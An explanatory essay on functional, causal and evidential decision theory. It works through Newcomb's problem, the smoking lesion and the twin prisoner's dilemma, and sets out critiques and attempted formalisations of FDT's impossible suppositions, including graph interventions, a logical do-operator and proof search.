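# Impossible suppositions in functional and causal decision theory

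## What the three decision theories ask you to suppose

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its options will lead to. Under most theories, the agent should take the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The theories differ in which probabilities they use. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of an outcome given the news that you have taken the option. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the probability that the outcome would come about if you took the option, holding fixed whatever your act does not affect. Functional decision theory (FDT), the newest of the three, comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function and ask what would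 happen if that function gave one output or another. According to MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), EDT agents pick the most auspicious action, CDT agents pick the action with the best effects, and FDT agents pick the output of their decision algorithm with the best effects "across all instances of that algorithm".

FDT relies on conditionals that suppose a mathematical function gives a different output from the one it actually gives. This is impossible, and there is no agreed method for reasoning from impossible suppositions. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, call this lack the main drawback of their theory relative to CDT. Critics hold that FDT has no content until someone supplies such a method. Several people have tried to supply one or to do without it. CDT also relies on conditionals, which raises the question of whether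 it is any better off.

### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the standard test case in 1969. You stand in front of two boxes. The clear one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already forecast your choice. Before leaving, she put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and put nothing in it if she expected you to take both. The dollar amounts represent how much you value each outcome, and you care about nothing else.

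Kocurek (2024) gives a formula for each of the three theories in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. Let Δ be the decision situation, a an option, s a state the world might be in, P your probabilities, and V(a, s) the value of taking a in s. Each formula sums over all the states.

EDT(Δ, a) = Σ P(s | a) × V(a, s)

CDT(Δ, a) = Σ P(s ‖ a) × V(a, s)

FDT(Δ, a) = Σ P(s ‖ δ(Δ) = a) × V(a, s)

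Here δ is the agent's decision function, which takes a situation and returns a choice. (Kocurek's δ scores every option, and the agent chooses the one with the top score, so his last formula has an extra step that makes no difference here.) The values V are the same in all three lines. The theories differ only in the bars and in what stands to the right of them.

The single bar in EDT is ordinary conditional probability. You throw away the possibilities in which you do not take the option and rescale the rest. Given that you take only the opaque box, the chance that it is full is 0.99, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that you take both, the chance that it is full is 0.01, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The EDT agent takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first figure, which looks like a slip.)

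The double bar in CDT stands for imaging, which moves the probability of each possible world to the world or worlds that would obtain if the supposition were true, rather than discarding possibilities as conditioning does. Suppose you think you are equally likely to take one box or two. Then your probabilities are 0.495 for one box and full, 0.005 for one box and empty, 0.005 for two boxes and full, and 0.495 for two boxes and empty. When you image on taking one box, the contents stay fixed, because they would have been the same had you left the clear box alone. So the 0.005 on "two boxes and full" moves to "one box and full", and the 0.495 on "two boxes and empty" moves to "one box and empty". The probability of a full box is then 0.5, whereas conditioning gave 0.99.

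The CDT agent takes both boxes whatever probability p she gives to the opaque box being full. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which is $1,000 more. A good predictor can follow this reasoning too, so it will usually have left her opaque box empty.

FDT also uses imaging, but on the proposition that the function δ, given this situation, returns a. The predictor made her forecast by modelling how you reason, so on Yudkowsky and Soares's view the forecast and your act both depend on what δ returns. They call this relation subjunctive dependence and illustrate it with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, yet both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describe such results as identical "for logical rather than causal reasons".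 When an FDT agent supposes that δ returns one-boxing, she lets the predictor's forecast change along with her act, and the box is full with probability 0.99. When she supposes that δ returns two-boxing, the probability is 0.01. The agent's expected payoffs are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, so she takes one.

The FDT agent gets the same numbers as the EDT agent, but for a different reason. The EDT agent uses 0.99 because her choice is evidence about the box, while the FDT agent uses it because she holds that the forecast would have been different if the function had been different. Both kinds of reasoning give the same results in Newcomb's problem, which is one reason the field needs other cases to tell them apart.

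### An if-clause that could not have been true

A counterfactual is a conditional about what would be the case if something were so, usually something that is not so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two examples: if Suzy had not thrown the rock, the window would not have shattered, but if Billy had not tied his shoes, it would have shattered anyway. Suzy might well have kept hold of the rock, so the first example supposes something possible. CDT's if-clauses do too, at least on their face, since "if I took both boxes" describes something a person in front of two boxes could do.

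The clause in FDT's formula differs in that it supposes an output of a function. If δ returns one-boxing on input Δ, then, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, there is no possible world in which it returns two-boxing on that input, just as there is none in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. A conditional that supposes otherwise is a counterpossible, a counterfactual whose if-clause could not have been true. An agent who compares two outputs of δ for the same input has to reason from at least one counterpossible, because δ returns at most one of them.

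The agent doesn't yet know which output her decision function gives, but her ignorance doesn't make the other outputs possible. Similarly, you may not know what 6288 + 1048 is, and for all you know it is 3159, but it still can't be 3159. Nor can the agent suppose instead that she might have had a different function, at least as Yudkowsky and Soares state the theory. On their account, she asks what would follow if "this very decision process" came to a different conclusion, with the process itself held fixed.

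Impossible suppositions are a problem for the standard account of counterfactuals, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis worked out in the late 1960s and early 1970s. On this account, "if A were so, B would be so" depends on the nearest worlds where A holds, meaning the possible worlds with A that most resemble the actual world. The conditional is true if B holds in all of them and false if B fails in any. The conditional about Suzy is true because the window is whole in the nearest worlds where she keeps her rock.

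If A is impossible, there are no worlds in which A holds, so none of the nearest such worlds is one where B fails. The conditional is therefore true in the way that "every unicorn in this room is asleep" is true, and the same reasoning works for any B. The view that every counterpossible is true is called vacuism. Williamson defends it in *Counterpossibles* and describes it as the orthodoxy that all such conditionals are true, "or at least not false".

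Plenty of philosophers find this hard to accept. *Williamson on counterpossibles* (Berto et al. 2018) uses one of Williamson's own examples against him, in which someone was asked what 5 + 7 is and answered "11". "If 5 + 7 were 13, he would have got that sum right" seems false, and "if 5 + 7 were 13, he would have got that sum wrong" seems true, since he said 11. For a vacuist both are true. FDT as it stands is incompatible with that result, because "if δ returned two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty" and "if δ returned two-boxing, the opaque box would be full" would both be true, and the formula requires them to have different probabilities.

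A more general doubt about the nearest-worlds account applies even when the if-clause is possible. The account needs a fact about which worlds are nearest. To deflate counterfactuals is to deny that there are objective facts about what would have happened, independent of context or of some reasoner's model. A contributor to the online discussion *Is Functional Decision Theory still an active area of research?* leans this way, preferring to treat counterfactuals as models and seeing no strong reason to believe, as Lewis did, that the worlds they describe exist. Deflation is a stronger claim than rejecting Lewis's worlds, since one can reject those worlds and still accept objective facts about what would have happened.

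Yudkowsky and Soares partly share this view. They describe the scenarios an agent imagines as mental or computational tools, like notes on scratch paper, rather than mind-independent worlds. But they also call the scenarios that EDT and CDT agents construct "malformed", which suggests that scenarios can fail to meet some standard. The critics mainly want to know where that standard comes from.

### Three further test cases

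The smoking lesion is the traditional problem case for EDT. It is set in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless. Some people have a lesion that makes them love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Of the people without the lesion, 1% get the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to you and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. The question is whether you should smoke.

In the simplest model, where smokers have the lesion and abstainers do not, Yudkowsky and Soares can reuse the probabilities from Newcomb's problem with the labels changed. For the EDT agent, smoking is worth $11,000 and abstaining $990,000, so she abstains, although abstaining does not improve her health. The CDT agent smokes, because the chance of cancer is the same either way and smoking adds $1,000. The FDT agent also smokes. The lesion does not compute her decision function or model anyone who does, so she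 holds it fixed when she supposes that the function has a different output. In the detailed model, her gain from smoking is p × $1,000, where p is the probability that she has the lesion, because the lesion determines which of two decision functions she runs, and the function she is reasoning about controls her act only if she has the lesion.

This case deserves only limited weight, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves advise philosophers to drop it. If everybody followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and the EDT agent would have no correlation to worry about. EDT also has a well-known reply, Ellery Eells's "tickle defence": an agent who notices her urge to smoke has already learned whatever she could learn about the lesion from smoking. The case is still useful for checking whether an account of FDT distinguishes mere correlation from dependence.

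*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), offers a cleaner check for the same thing. It keeps the boxes of Newcomb's problem but changes the predictor, who now looks only for a gene that some people are born with and that correlates with two-boxing. She is still right 99% of the time. An EDT agent with no other information about her genes again expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, so she takes one. A CDT agent takes both. An FDT agent is supposed to take both too, because a gene doesn't carry out anyone's reasoning, and with its presence held fixed, taking the second box adds $1,000.

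MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, thinks this verdict is embarrassing for FDT. He imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and he notes that most ways of predicting a person are of this kind and involve nothing like running the person's algorithm. If FDT agents take both boxes in all these cases, they take both boxes in most versions of the problem that was meant to support the theory. He doubts that anyone drawn to one-boxing was drawn to it because of how the predictor made her prediction. I think this is a fair complaint about FDT's motivation, though the theory's defenders appear committed to the verdict.

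The last case has no predictor. You and a twin sit in separate rooms, and each of you must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Neither choice affects the other, but you know that the two of you reason in the same way, which for FDT means that you both compute the same function. The CDT agent defects because defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. Her twin defects too, so each gets $1,000. The EDT agent cooperates because cooperating would be evidence that the twin cooperates too. The FDT agent cooperates because, if the function returned "defect", it would do so in both rooms, so she compares $1,000,000 for cooperating with $1,000 for defecting.

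| Case | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, predictor models your reasoning | one box | two boxes | one box |
| Smoking lesion | abstain | smoke | smoke |
| Newcomb, predictor checks a gene | one box | two boxes | two boxes |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a twin | cooperate | defect | cooperate |

### Four questions for a recasting

Kocurek divides the complaint against FDT into two premises: the theory needs probabilities for counterpossibles, and nobody has a satisfactory account of counterpossibles. A defender of FDT can dispute either premise. We can call the result a recasting, meaning a restatement of FDT that explains the impossible supposition in terms of something better understood or replaces it with something better understood. Recastings differ considerably in technical detail, but the same four questions apply to all of them.

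To keep FDT's verdicts in the test cases, the recasting must reproduce the whole right-hand column of the table. Either verdict is easy to get alone, since EDT already recommends one-boxing against a predictor who models you and CDT already recommends smoking. The hard part is to get both from one rule. Whether the verdicts are correct is a separate question, and MacAskill and the defenders of FDT will continue to disagree about it.

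The twin case stipulates a shared function, but real predictors rarely compute exactly the same function as the agent, and it is disputed whether functional decision theory gives an answer in such cases. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that Newcomb's predictor does not literally run the agent's function. She has an accurate representation of it, and they hold that an imperfect model weakens the dependence without removing it. Bentham's Bulldog replies that the theory gives no answer here. If your function in fact returns one-boxing, it is unclear what the predictor's function, a different piece of mathematics, would return in the impossible case where yours returns two-boxing. The same problem arises for your brother's function, which resembles yours in some respects and not in others. MacAskill adds that it can be unclear whether two systems compute the same function at all. A foreign calculator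 might show a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. It computes the same function as ours if the minus sign there means "positive", and a different function if it does not, and he sees no further fact that settles which.

FDT risks turning into either EDT or CDT. Bentham's Bulldog considers and rejects an obvious repair, which is to ask how much money you would expect to have if you learned that your function returns one-boxing, and how much if you learned that it returns two-boxing. This gives definite numbers, but they are based on conditional probabilities, as in EDT. In the gene case, learning that your function returns one-boxing is evidence that you lack the gene, so the repaired theory recommends taking one box, contrary to FDT's own verdict. Bentham's Bulldog calls the result "updateless EDT", meaning EDT applied from a standpoint that ignores what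 you have since observed.

Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that FDT can instead be read as a form of CDT. Parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper read as if the dispute were over what would happen if you took only the opaque box, and FDT's defenders held that you would find a million in it. But Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper, Sobel, and Joyce all define the value of an act by what would be the case if you performed it. On this reading, FDT is CDT in their sense plus an unusual view about which conditionals are true.

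One question is whether FDT still says what it is rational to do now. In an example from Schwarz, you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who pays, and you will never face anything similar again. The FDT agent refuses because people who refuse seldom receive such threats. Schwarz finds this insane, since the threat has already arrived. He allows that an engineer who wanted an agent to do well over its lifetime might have reason to build one that refuses. MacAskill could not tell from the paper whether FDT assesses acts, agents, decision procedures or the outputs of procedures.

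The difference matters because a recasting can become sensible by dropping the question of which act to choose. A causal decision theorist can accept advice about which dispositions to acquire, or which decision rule to install in a machine. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a CDT agent would gladly bind herself to one-boxing if she could do it before the predictor made the forecast. But she denies that she has any reason to leave the $1,000 behind once the forecast has been made and the boxes are in front of her.

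## The original proposal: setting the output of a mathematical function

Yudkowsky and Soares handle the impossible supposition with a graph. One node stands for the output of the agent's decision function, and arrows run from it to whatever depends on that output. To suppose that the function returns one-boxing, the agent sets the node directly to "one-boxing" and works out what changes further along the arrows. She doesn't have to describe a world in which mathematics is different, but she does have to know where the arrows go. Most objections to the proposal concern how she could know this, or whether there is any fact about where they go.

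### Interventions on a graph

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the method for ordinary causes. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Low air pressure, for example, makes a barometer's needle fall and also brings storms, so arrows run from the pressure to both the needle and the storm. You should expect a storm if you see the needle fall, but not if you push it down with your finger. Pushing the needle is an intervention, which Pearl writes as do(needle = low). You set the variable, cut the arrows into it, and follow the arrows out of it, recomputing each node you reach and leaving all other probabilities unchanged.

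Yudkowsky and Soares use interventions to state both CDT and FDT. The intervention does the job that imaging did in Kocurek's formulas. If E(V | ...) is the expected value under the supposition after the bar, the two rules are:

CDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(act = a))

FDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(δ(Δ) = a))

In the CDT agent's graph for Newcomb's problem, her predisposition causes both her act and the prediction. The prediction determines what is in the opaque box, and her act and the box's contents determine her payoff. When she sets her act to one-boxing, she cuts the arrow from her predisposition to her act and recomputes only the payoff. Her act does not affect what is in the box, so the box is as likely to be full as before, and the expected payoff of two-boxing is $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing.

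The FDT agent's graph has a node for the output of δ where the CDT agent's has one for a predisposition, so she has to assign probabilities to mathematical facts as well as physical ones. For instance, she might have a variable for the value of 6288 + 1048, with most of its probability on 7336. The node for δ is trickier because δ takes the agent's whole model of the world as an input, so the model has to contain a node whose name refers to the model itself. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this self-reference harmless. Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that data structures can contain accurate representations of themselves, and the agent can have a node for δ's output without knowing its value.

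They would have liked a more general operator, called "true", that takes any mathematical sentence and updates the agent's probabilities to the scenario where that sentence holds. With it, you could ask how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They admit that it is not clear how to define such an operator. They use Pearl's operator instead, which requires someone to supply a graph of how each mathematical variable affects the others.

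### Newcomb's problem and the twin, worked on the graph

In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from δ to the agent's act and another from δ to the prediction. A separate node represents whether the predictor gets it right, which has probability 0.99. When the agent sets δ to one-boxing, she is certain to one-box, and the prediction is "one box" if the predictor gets it right, so the opaque box is full with probability 0.99. When she sets δ to two-boxing, her act and the prediction both change, and the box is full with probability 0.01. The expected payoffs are therefore the familiar $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so she takes one box.

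An agent who knows that she follows FDT will be nearly certain that she is going to take one box, and so 99% sure that the box is full. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this gives her no reason to take the second box as well, because she can't evaluate two-boxing while holding her belief about the box fixed. To imagine two-boxing she has to reset δ, which also changes the prediction. They compare this with expecting elliptic curves to have different properties if Fermat's last theorem were false. Her reasoning doesn't require a signal to travel back in time.

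In the twin case, arrows run from δ to your act and to your twin's act. Setting δ sets both acts, so the only outcomes to compare are mutual cooperation and mutual defection. A CDT agent's causal graph has no arrow from her act to her twin's, so she defects.

The arithmetic is easy if the twin computes exactly your function. In Levinstein and Soares's version, however, the other prisoner runs the agent's algorithm or "a close approximation of" it. Suppose the twin's choice would match yours with probability r, whichever choice your function returned. Cooperating is then worth r × $1,000,000, and defecting is worth r × $1,000 + (1 − r) × $1,001,000. Cooperating is better whenever r is above 0.5005, so even a loose connection between the two choices is enough. The difficulty is in estimating r. An EDT agent could estimate her version of it from how often similar people make the same choice.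 But the FDT agent needs the probability that her twin would match an output her function does not in fact give, and the frequency of past matches does not measure that.

In the smoking lesion problem, a CDT agent can reuse her graph from Newcomb's problem with new labels, but an FDT agent also has to leave out the arrow from δ to the cancer. The probabilities are the same in both problems, so she can't have inferred that difference from them.

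### Where the arrows come from

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that their equation for FDT rests on "shakier philosophical foundations" than the one for CDT, because Pearl has explained how to work out causal structure from observation and experiment, and nobody has done the same for other kinds of subjunctive dependence. They call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT, and they don't claim that Pearl's framework can solve it. Levinstein and Soares concede that a full specification of FDT needs both an account of counterfactuals with logically impossible if-clauses and a notion of similarity between algorithms. They leave both to future work because they think the theory's verdicts are clear in the cases they discuss. That is hard to accept for the twin case, where the phrase "close approximation" already depends on the missing notion of similarity.

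You can learn a causal graph because its variables vary. A barometer's needle is high on some days and low on others, and you can push it and see whether storms follow. Often you can also learn something just by observing. The needle and the storm are correlated, but once you know the air pressure, knowing the needle's position doesn't help you predict the storm any better. This pattern, called conditional independence, rules out a graph in which the only connection between the needle and the storm is an arrow from one to the other.

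The output of δ on a given input never varies, and no experimenter can change it. A variable that always has the same value is uncorrelated with everything, so there is no pattern from which to infer causal arrows. You could build a second machine with a different decision function and observe how predictors respond to it, but that would be an experiment on another function, and whether it bears on yours is again a question about similarity. The only variation is among the outputs that a reasoner considers possible before working out what δ returns.

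Yudkowsky and Soares find that supposing you used a different decision function doesn't avoid the problem, even though that supposition is at least possible. Suppose your actual function is d, and you imagine using another function, f. The predictor forecasts the output of d. For her forecast to match your imagined act, you have to imagine her forecasting as if d behaved like f, which it doesn't and couldn't.

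They nevertheless regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would be true if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent needs much less, since she only has to ask how this predictor's forecast would change if her function returned something else, and people seem to manage such questions. But in these examples people reason well when they don't know the answer, and FDT also needs them to do so when they know it. A mathematician who supposes that the conjecture is false is asking what follows, and she drops the supposition once somebody proves the conjecture. The FDT agent has to keep hers after she has worked out what she will do, as the nearly certain one-boxer does.

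Defenders of FDT also point out that CDT takes its graph as given, and some doubt that the causal graph is always easier to learn. Suppose a robot repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself. It would quickly notice that the other player's moves always match its own, and it might conclude that it controls the other player long before it found out that the two programs run on separate computers. It would then draw the arrow that FDT requires. The same defenders grant that this would be a lucky accident, because the robot would have confused two kinds of dependence rather than learned to recognise one of them. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and charge that CDT's own interventions suppose something impossible. The discussion of determinism covers this charge.

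### Whether two systems run the same function

Even with a method for learning the arrows, applying FDT would require knowing which physical systems they point to. MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about this. He thinks a predictor's simulation of you is ambiguous in the same way as the minus sign on his foreign calculator. The simulation ends in a physical state that represents one-boxing only under some interpretation. FDT recommends taking one box if the predictor is interpreted as having run your algorithm, and both boxes if she is interpreted as having run a different one. MacAskill considers the choice between these interpretations arbitrary.

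Existing theories of computation don't obviously help. According to most of them, a system runs an algorithm if some mapping takes the system's physical states to the algorithm's states. Many such mappings exist, so a single system runs many algorithms at once. MacAskill asks what would follow if some part of the US economy happened to match your decision function. To suppose that the function returned something else, you would have to suppose that the economy was different too, and that would change the value of your options in a way unrelated to your choice.

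Bentham's Bulldog repeats the calculator example, and a reader replied that the philosopher David Chalmers has already shown how to settle such cases. On Chalmers's account, a system runs a computation only if its internal parts pass from state to state as the computation prescribes. By that standard, the two calculators run the same algorithm with different labels on the display. This settles the case of the minus sign and probably that of the economy, but the standard may draw distinctions that are too fine for FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares allow their two calculators to differ in design, and FDT requires the answers of those calculators to vary together. Under Chalmers's standard, two designs that add in different ways could count as running different algorithms even though they compute the same function.

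Other defenders set the question of identity aside and ask whether knowing one system's output would help you work out the other's. Relabelling doesn't change the answer. Suppose you are a program in a red room and your twin is in a blue one. Your twin is written in a programming language that differs from yours only in that capital and small letters are swapped. Assume that you cooperate. If your program treats the two colours alike, swapping "red" and "blue" throughout the record of your computation gives a correct record of the same program running in the blue room, so it would cooperate there too. Translating the program into your twin's language doesn't change what it does, so your twin also cooperates. If you assume instead that you defect, the same steps show that your twin defects.

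This argument doesn't require deciding what anyone's symbols mean, but it no longer uses an intervention. You assume an output and prove what follows, rather than setting a node and following arrows that someone has drawn. If the assumption is false, you may be able to prove too much, including contradictory conclusions.

Defenders add that anyone who explains the mind in terms of computation needs there to be facts about which computations a system runs. Without such facts, their view would imply that there is no fact about whether an animal is in pain. This argument has some force, but only against people who hold that view. The defenders who make it acknowledge that it doesn't supply the account FDT needs. They agree that a theory on which everything runs countless algorithms at once would be unsatisfactory.

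### Predictors who improve by degrees

MacAskill also argues that FDT's recommendations change abruptly at implausible points. In his example, a physical process tends to make people one-box and also tends to put money in the opaque box. FDT treats this as a mere correlation, like the lesion, and recommends taking both boxes. If the process instead works through a person, who sees that it will make you one-box and puts the money in, MacAskill presumes that FDT's defenders will recommend one box, because someone is now making a prediction. He finds it arbitrary that a go-between should matter so much, and adds that she might understand only part of what she is doing, or none of it. He then imagines a series of cases in which the process itself gradually becomes more elaborate until it amounts to a predictor. At some point in the series, a tiny physical change would switch FDT's recommendation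 from two boxes to one.

The go-between is less of a problem for FDT than MacAskill supposes. She does what the predictor who checks a gene does, and FDT recommends taking both boxes against that predictor. FDT's recommendation depends on whether someone models your reasoning, and a person who only observes a cause of your behaviour does not. The gradual series is harder to answer. It runs from something like a gene to something like a simulation, and FDT gives different verdicts at the two ends, so its verdict has to change somewhere in between.

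Defenders reply that this happens in every theory that maximises expected value, including CDT. If one option is worth 1 and another 0.999, a very small change can reverse the recommendation. Suppose a coin decides whether your act affects the contents of the box, and the coin's bias is changed gradually. At some bias CDT's recommendation changes, even if the overall correlation between acts and contents stays the same.

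Such reversals are harmless because the values of the options change gradually and the options are nearly tied when the recommendation changes. FDT's reversal would be harmless in the same way if subjunctive dependence came in degrees. Suppose that r, again the probability that the forecast would match the output of your function, rises slowly from 0.5, where the forecast doesn't depend on you, to 0.99. The recommendation changes at 0.5005, where each option is worth $500,500. If dependence were all or nothing, one small step would instead turn a $1,000 advantage for two-boxing into a $979,000 advantage for one-boxing, and MacAskill's complaint would be justified. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want dependence to come in degrees, since they allow an imperfect model to weaken it, but they have no scale for measuring it.

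### Predictors who are not copies

Bentham's Bulldog argues that FDT fails without a scale, because hardly any predictor runs an exact copy of your decision function. If there is no fact about what a different program would return in the impossible case, FDT recommends nothing even in Newcomb's problem.

Using conditional probabilities would give an answer, but it would turn the theory into a kind of EDT, as the gene case shows. Bentham's Bulldog considers a narrower repair, which counts only what you would expect other algorithms to return if yours returned a given option. A lesion is not an algorithm, so on this version you could smoke. But suppose an algorithm checks whether you have the lesion and, if you do, damages your health and makes you more likely to smoke. Its output is correlated with yours, so under the repaired theory you should abstain. A satisfactory measure of how one algorithm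 bears on another could not rely on how often their choices agree, and it would have to ignore irrelevant similarities, such as whether two people make similar jokes. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that any privileged measure like this exists.

MacAskill reaches a similar conclusion by applying the nearest-worlds account to the nearest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. The laws of nature depend on mathematics, so either mathematics there is radically different, or a contradiction is true and everything follows from it. Either way, that world has no atoms and nothing of value, so an agent who compared her options in this way would be comparing worthless worlds. The graph avoids this result because an intervention changes only what is downstream of the node. But someone has to decide that the predictor's forecast is downstream of δ and that the rest of arithmetic isn't. Until there is a principled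 way to decide this, MacAskill regards FDT as a "promissory note" rather than a new decision theory.

Defenders can respond in two ways to predictors who use cruder methods, such as MacAskill's predictor who goes by whether you are Scottish or English. They can accept that FDT recommends taking both boxes there, as the decision theorist Abram Demski suggested to MacAskill. Or they can argue that the regularity the predictor relies on may exist for the right kind of reason. Suppose that you are Scottish and that a fairy tale, which a tenth of Scots heard as children, influences how you choose. If your function returned a different answer, those Scots might choose differently too, and the forecast might shift slightly, though perhaps not by enough to matter. This reasoning is sensible, but it assumes that there is an answer to how other people's functions would differ, which Bentham's Bulldog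 denies.

Bentham's Bulldog raises a further puzzle. Someone who has been psychologically identical to you until now defects against you in a prisoner's dilemma, so it seems that you should defect too. But if you defect, the two of you run the same algorithm after all, and you should cooperate. If you cooperate, your algorithms differ, and you should defect. The puzzle arises only if your choice helps to determine whether you share an algorithm. A defender of functional decision theory can avoid it by holding that how the two of you reason settles the matter before either of you chooses. The puzzle is a reason not to define sameness of algorithm by sameness of behaviour, but it leaves open how to define it instead.

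### A logical do-operator

The 2026 post *Operationalizing FDT* tries to supply some of what is missing. It separates two tasks: defining the intervention on a graph that contains logical facts, and constructing the graph. It makes more progress on the definition.

The test case is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are dying in the desert, and a driver will take you to town only if she predicts that you will pay her once you are there. Being saved is worth 1,000 to you and paying costs you 1. You are now in town and know it. A CDT agent sees nothing to gain by paying, so drivers who can foresee this leave the agent in the desert. FDT's defenders want the agent to pay, because the driver's decision depends on whether "my algorithm pays" is true. Setting it to "yes" yields 999, and setting it to "no" yields 0.

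To get this result, you have to do something about your knowledge that you are already in town. This problem can't arise in an ordinary causal graph, because everything downstream of your act lies in the future and you haven't observed it. After you cut the arrows into the node, it makes no difference whether you forget the downstream facts before you condition on the value you want to suppose. In a logical graph, you may have already observed something downstream of your decision, so forgetting those facts can change the result. The post lists the possibilities.

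| Cut the arrows into the node? | Forget what is downstream? | Pay the driver? |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no |
| yes | yes | yes |
| no (plain EDT) | no | no |
| no | yes | yes |

An operator that gets you to pay without a prior commitment must therefore include forgetting. Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same verdict differently. Their agent uses an observation to choose which node to set, such as "what my function returns when I am in town", instead of conditioning on it.

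Whether to cut the incoming arrows as well is less clear. Suppose you have found a proof that either you will die soon or you will burn $10, but not both, and that burning the money is not upstream of dying. If you forget without cutting, you preserve the correlation and burn the money, whereas if you also cut, you keep the money. *Operationalizing FDT* leans towards cutting but leaves the choice open.

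Under the recipe, the agent also never updates on observations, because she would otherwise count some of her evidence twice. Suppose a fair coin is tossed out of your sight, and you wake once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of having woken before. On one popular view, waking should make you think tails is twice as likely as heads. If you also count the winnings from both wakings when deciding whether to bet on tails, you will accept odds of 4 to 1. An agent who never updates avoids this error, but she has to distinguish between working out a proof in her head, which is allowed to change her probabilities, and reading the answer off a calculator, which is not. The post calls this boundary arbitrary and ugly.

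*Operationalizing FDT* proposes using conditional independence to find the graph, as Pearl does. While a reasoner is still uncertain about some mathematical facts, the probabilities she assigns to them have patterns. These patterns disappear once she knows the facts, so she would have to go back to a time when she didn't. She might be able to do this by returning to an earlier step of a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them over time.

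Conditional independence doesn't always show which way an arrow points. In Newcomb's problem, your act and the forecast are independent given δ's output, leaving aside slips of the hand and errors in the forecast. The same would be true if the arrows ran from the act to δ and from δ to the forecast. But on that graph, setting δ's output would remove the arrow from the act to δ and leave the act unchanged. The post acknowledges that different graphs can fit the same probabilities, but argues that real graphs contain so many variables that some further pattern will usually reveal the direction.

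The post's other proposal works even for facts that you already know. It counts two mathematical facts as dependent if their shortest proofs share structure, so that proving both together takes a shorter proof than the two separate proofs combined. The post would extend this from proofs to the looser arguments that people use in practice. This is the closest proposal so far to the measure that Bentham's Bulldog asks for, since it compares programs without counting how often their choices agree. A proof about the foreign calculator's display would share nearly all its structure with a proof about ours. But two programs could also share a lot of routine code that has no bearing on the decision, so the measure would again count irrelevant similarities.

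A reader of the post noticed a more basic limitation. Shared structure can show that two facts are connected, but not that one makes the other less likely, since having a proof of one statement never makes another harder to prove. FDT depends on what the predictor's program would return if δ returned something other than its actual output, and an overlap between the proofs of two true statements doesn't contain that information.

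In the full recipe, the agent first writes down an intuitive guess at the graph, then checks it against the patterns of independence and revises it until it fits. *Operationalizing FDT* acknowledges that a proper formalisation would not need the guess. It also leaves open what should happen in the smoking lesion, which it describes as too confusing to sort out, so it doesn't show that its operator gives both verdicts FDT was meant to combine.

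## Deriving the consequences of each action by proof

The graph approach cannot be used until someone supplies the arrows. An agent that has the source code of its environment might not need them. If everything in the environment, including the agent, runs as a program, the agent can take "my program outputs a" as a premise and search for a proof of what the payoff is. This requires only ordinary logic, not a theory of counterpossibles. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) compared this method with the graph approach in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* and found neither satisfactory.

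They present both as versions of updateless decision theory (UDT), a forerunner of FDT that Wei Dai proposed in 2009 and that also evaluates the possible outputs of the agent's algorithm. With the graph, they still faced the familiar problems of recognising the agent's algorithm in other systems and working out how a change to it affects algorithms that merely resemble it. They saw proof search as a way to avoid both problems, since a proof that the agent's output leads to a certain outcome already establishes how the two are connected.

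### Searching for the best provable outcome

Let A() be the agent's program and E() the program of its environment, which contains A() and computes the outcome. The agent looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. It lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome o in turn, it goes through its list of actions and checks for each action a whether PA proves "A() = a → E() = o". It takes the first action for which it finds a proof. If it finds none for any outcome, it takes the first action on its list of actions.

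Soares and Fallenstein apply this to a prisoner's dilemma with a twin, in which exploiting the other player yields 3, mutual cooperation 2, mutual defection 1 and being exploited 0. The agent first looks for a proof that one of its actions yields 3. It finds none for cooperating, and none for defecting, because the twin would defect too. It then tries 2, finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, and cooperates, without having been told where in the environment its twin is.

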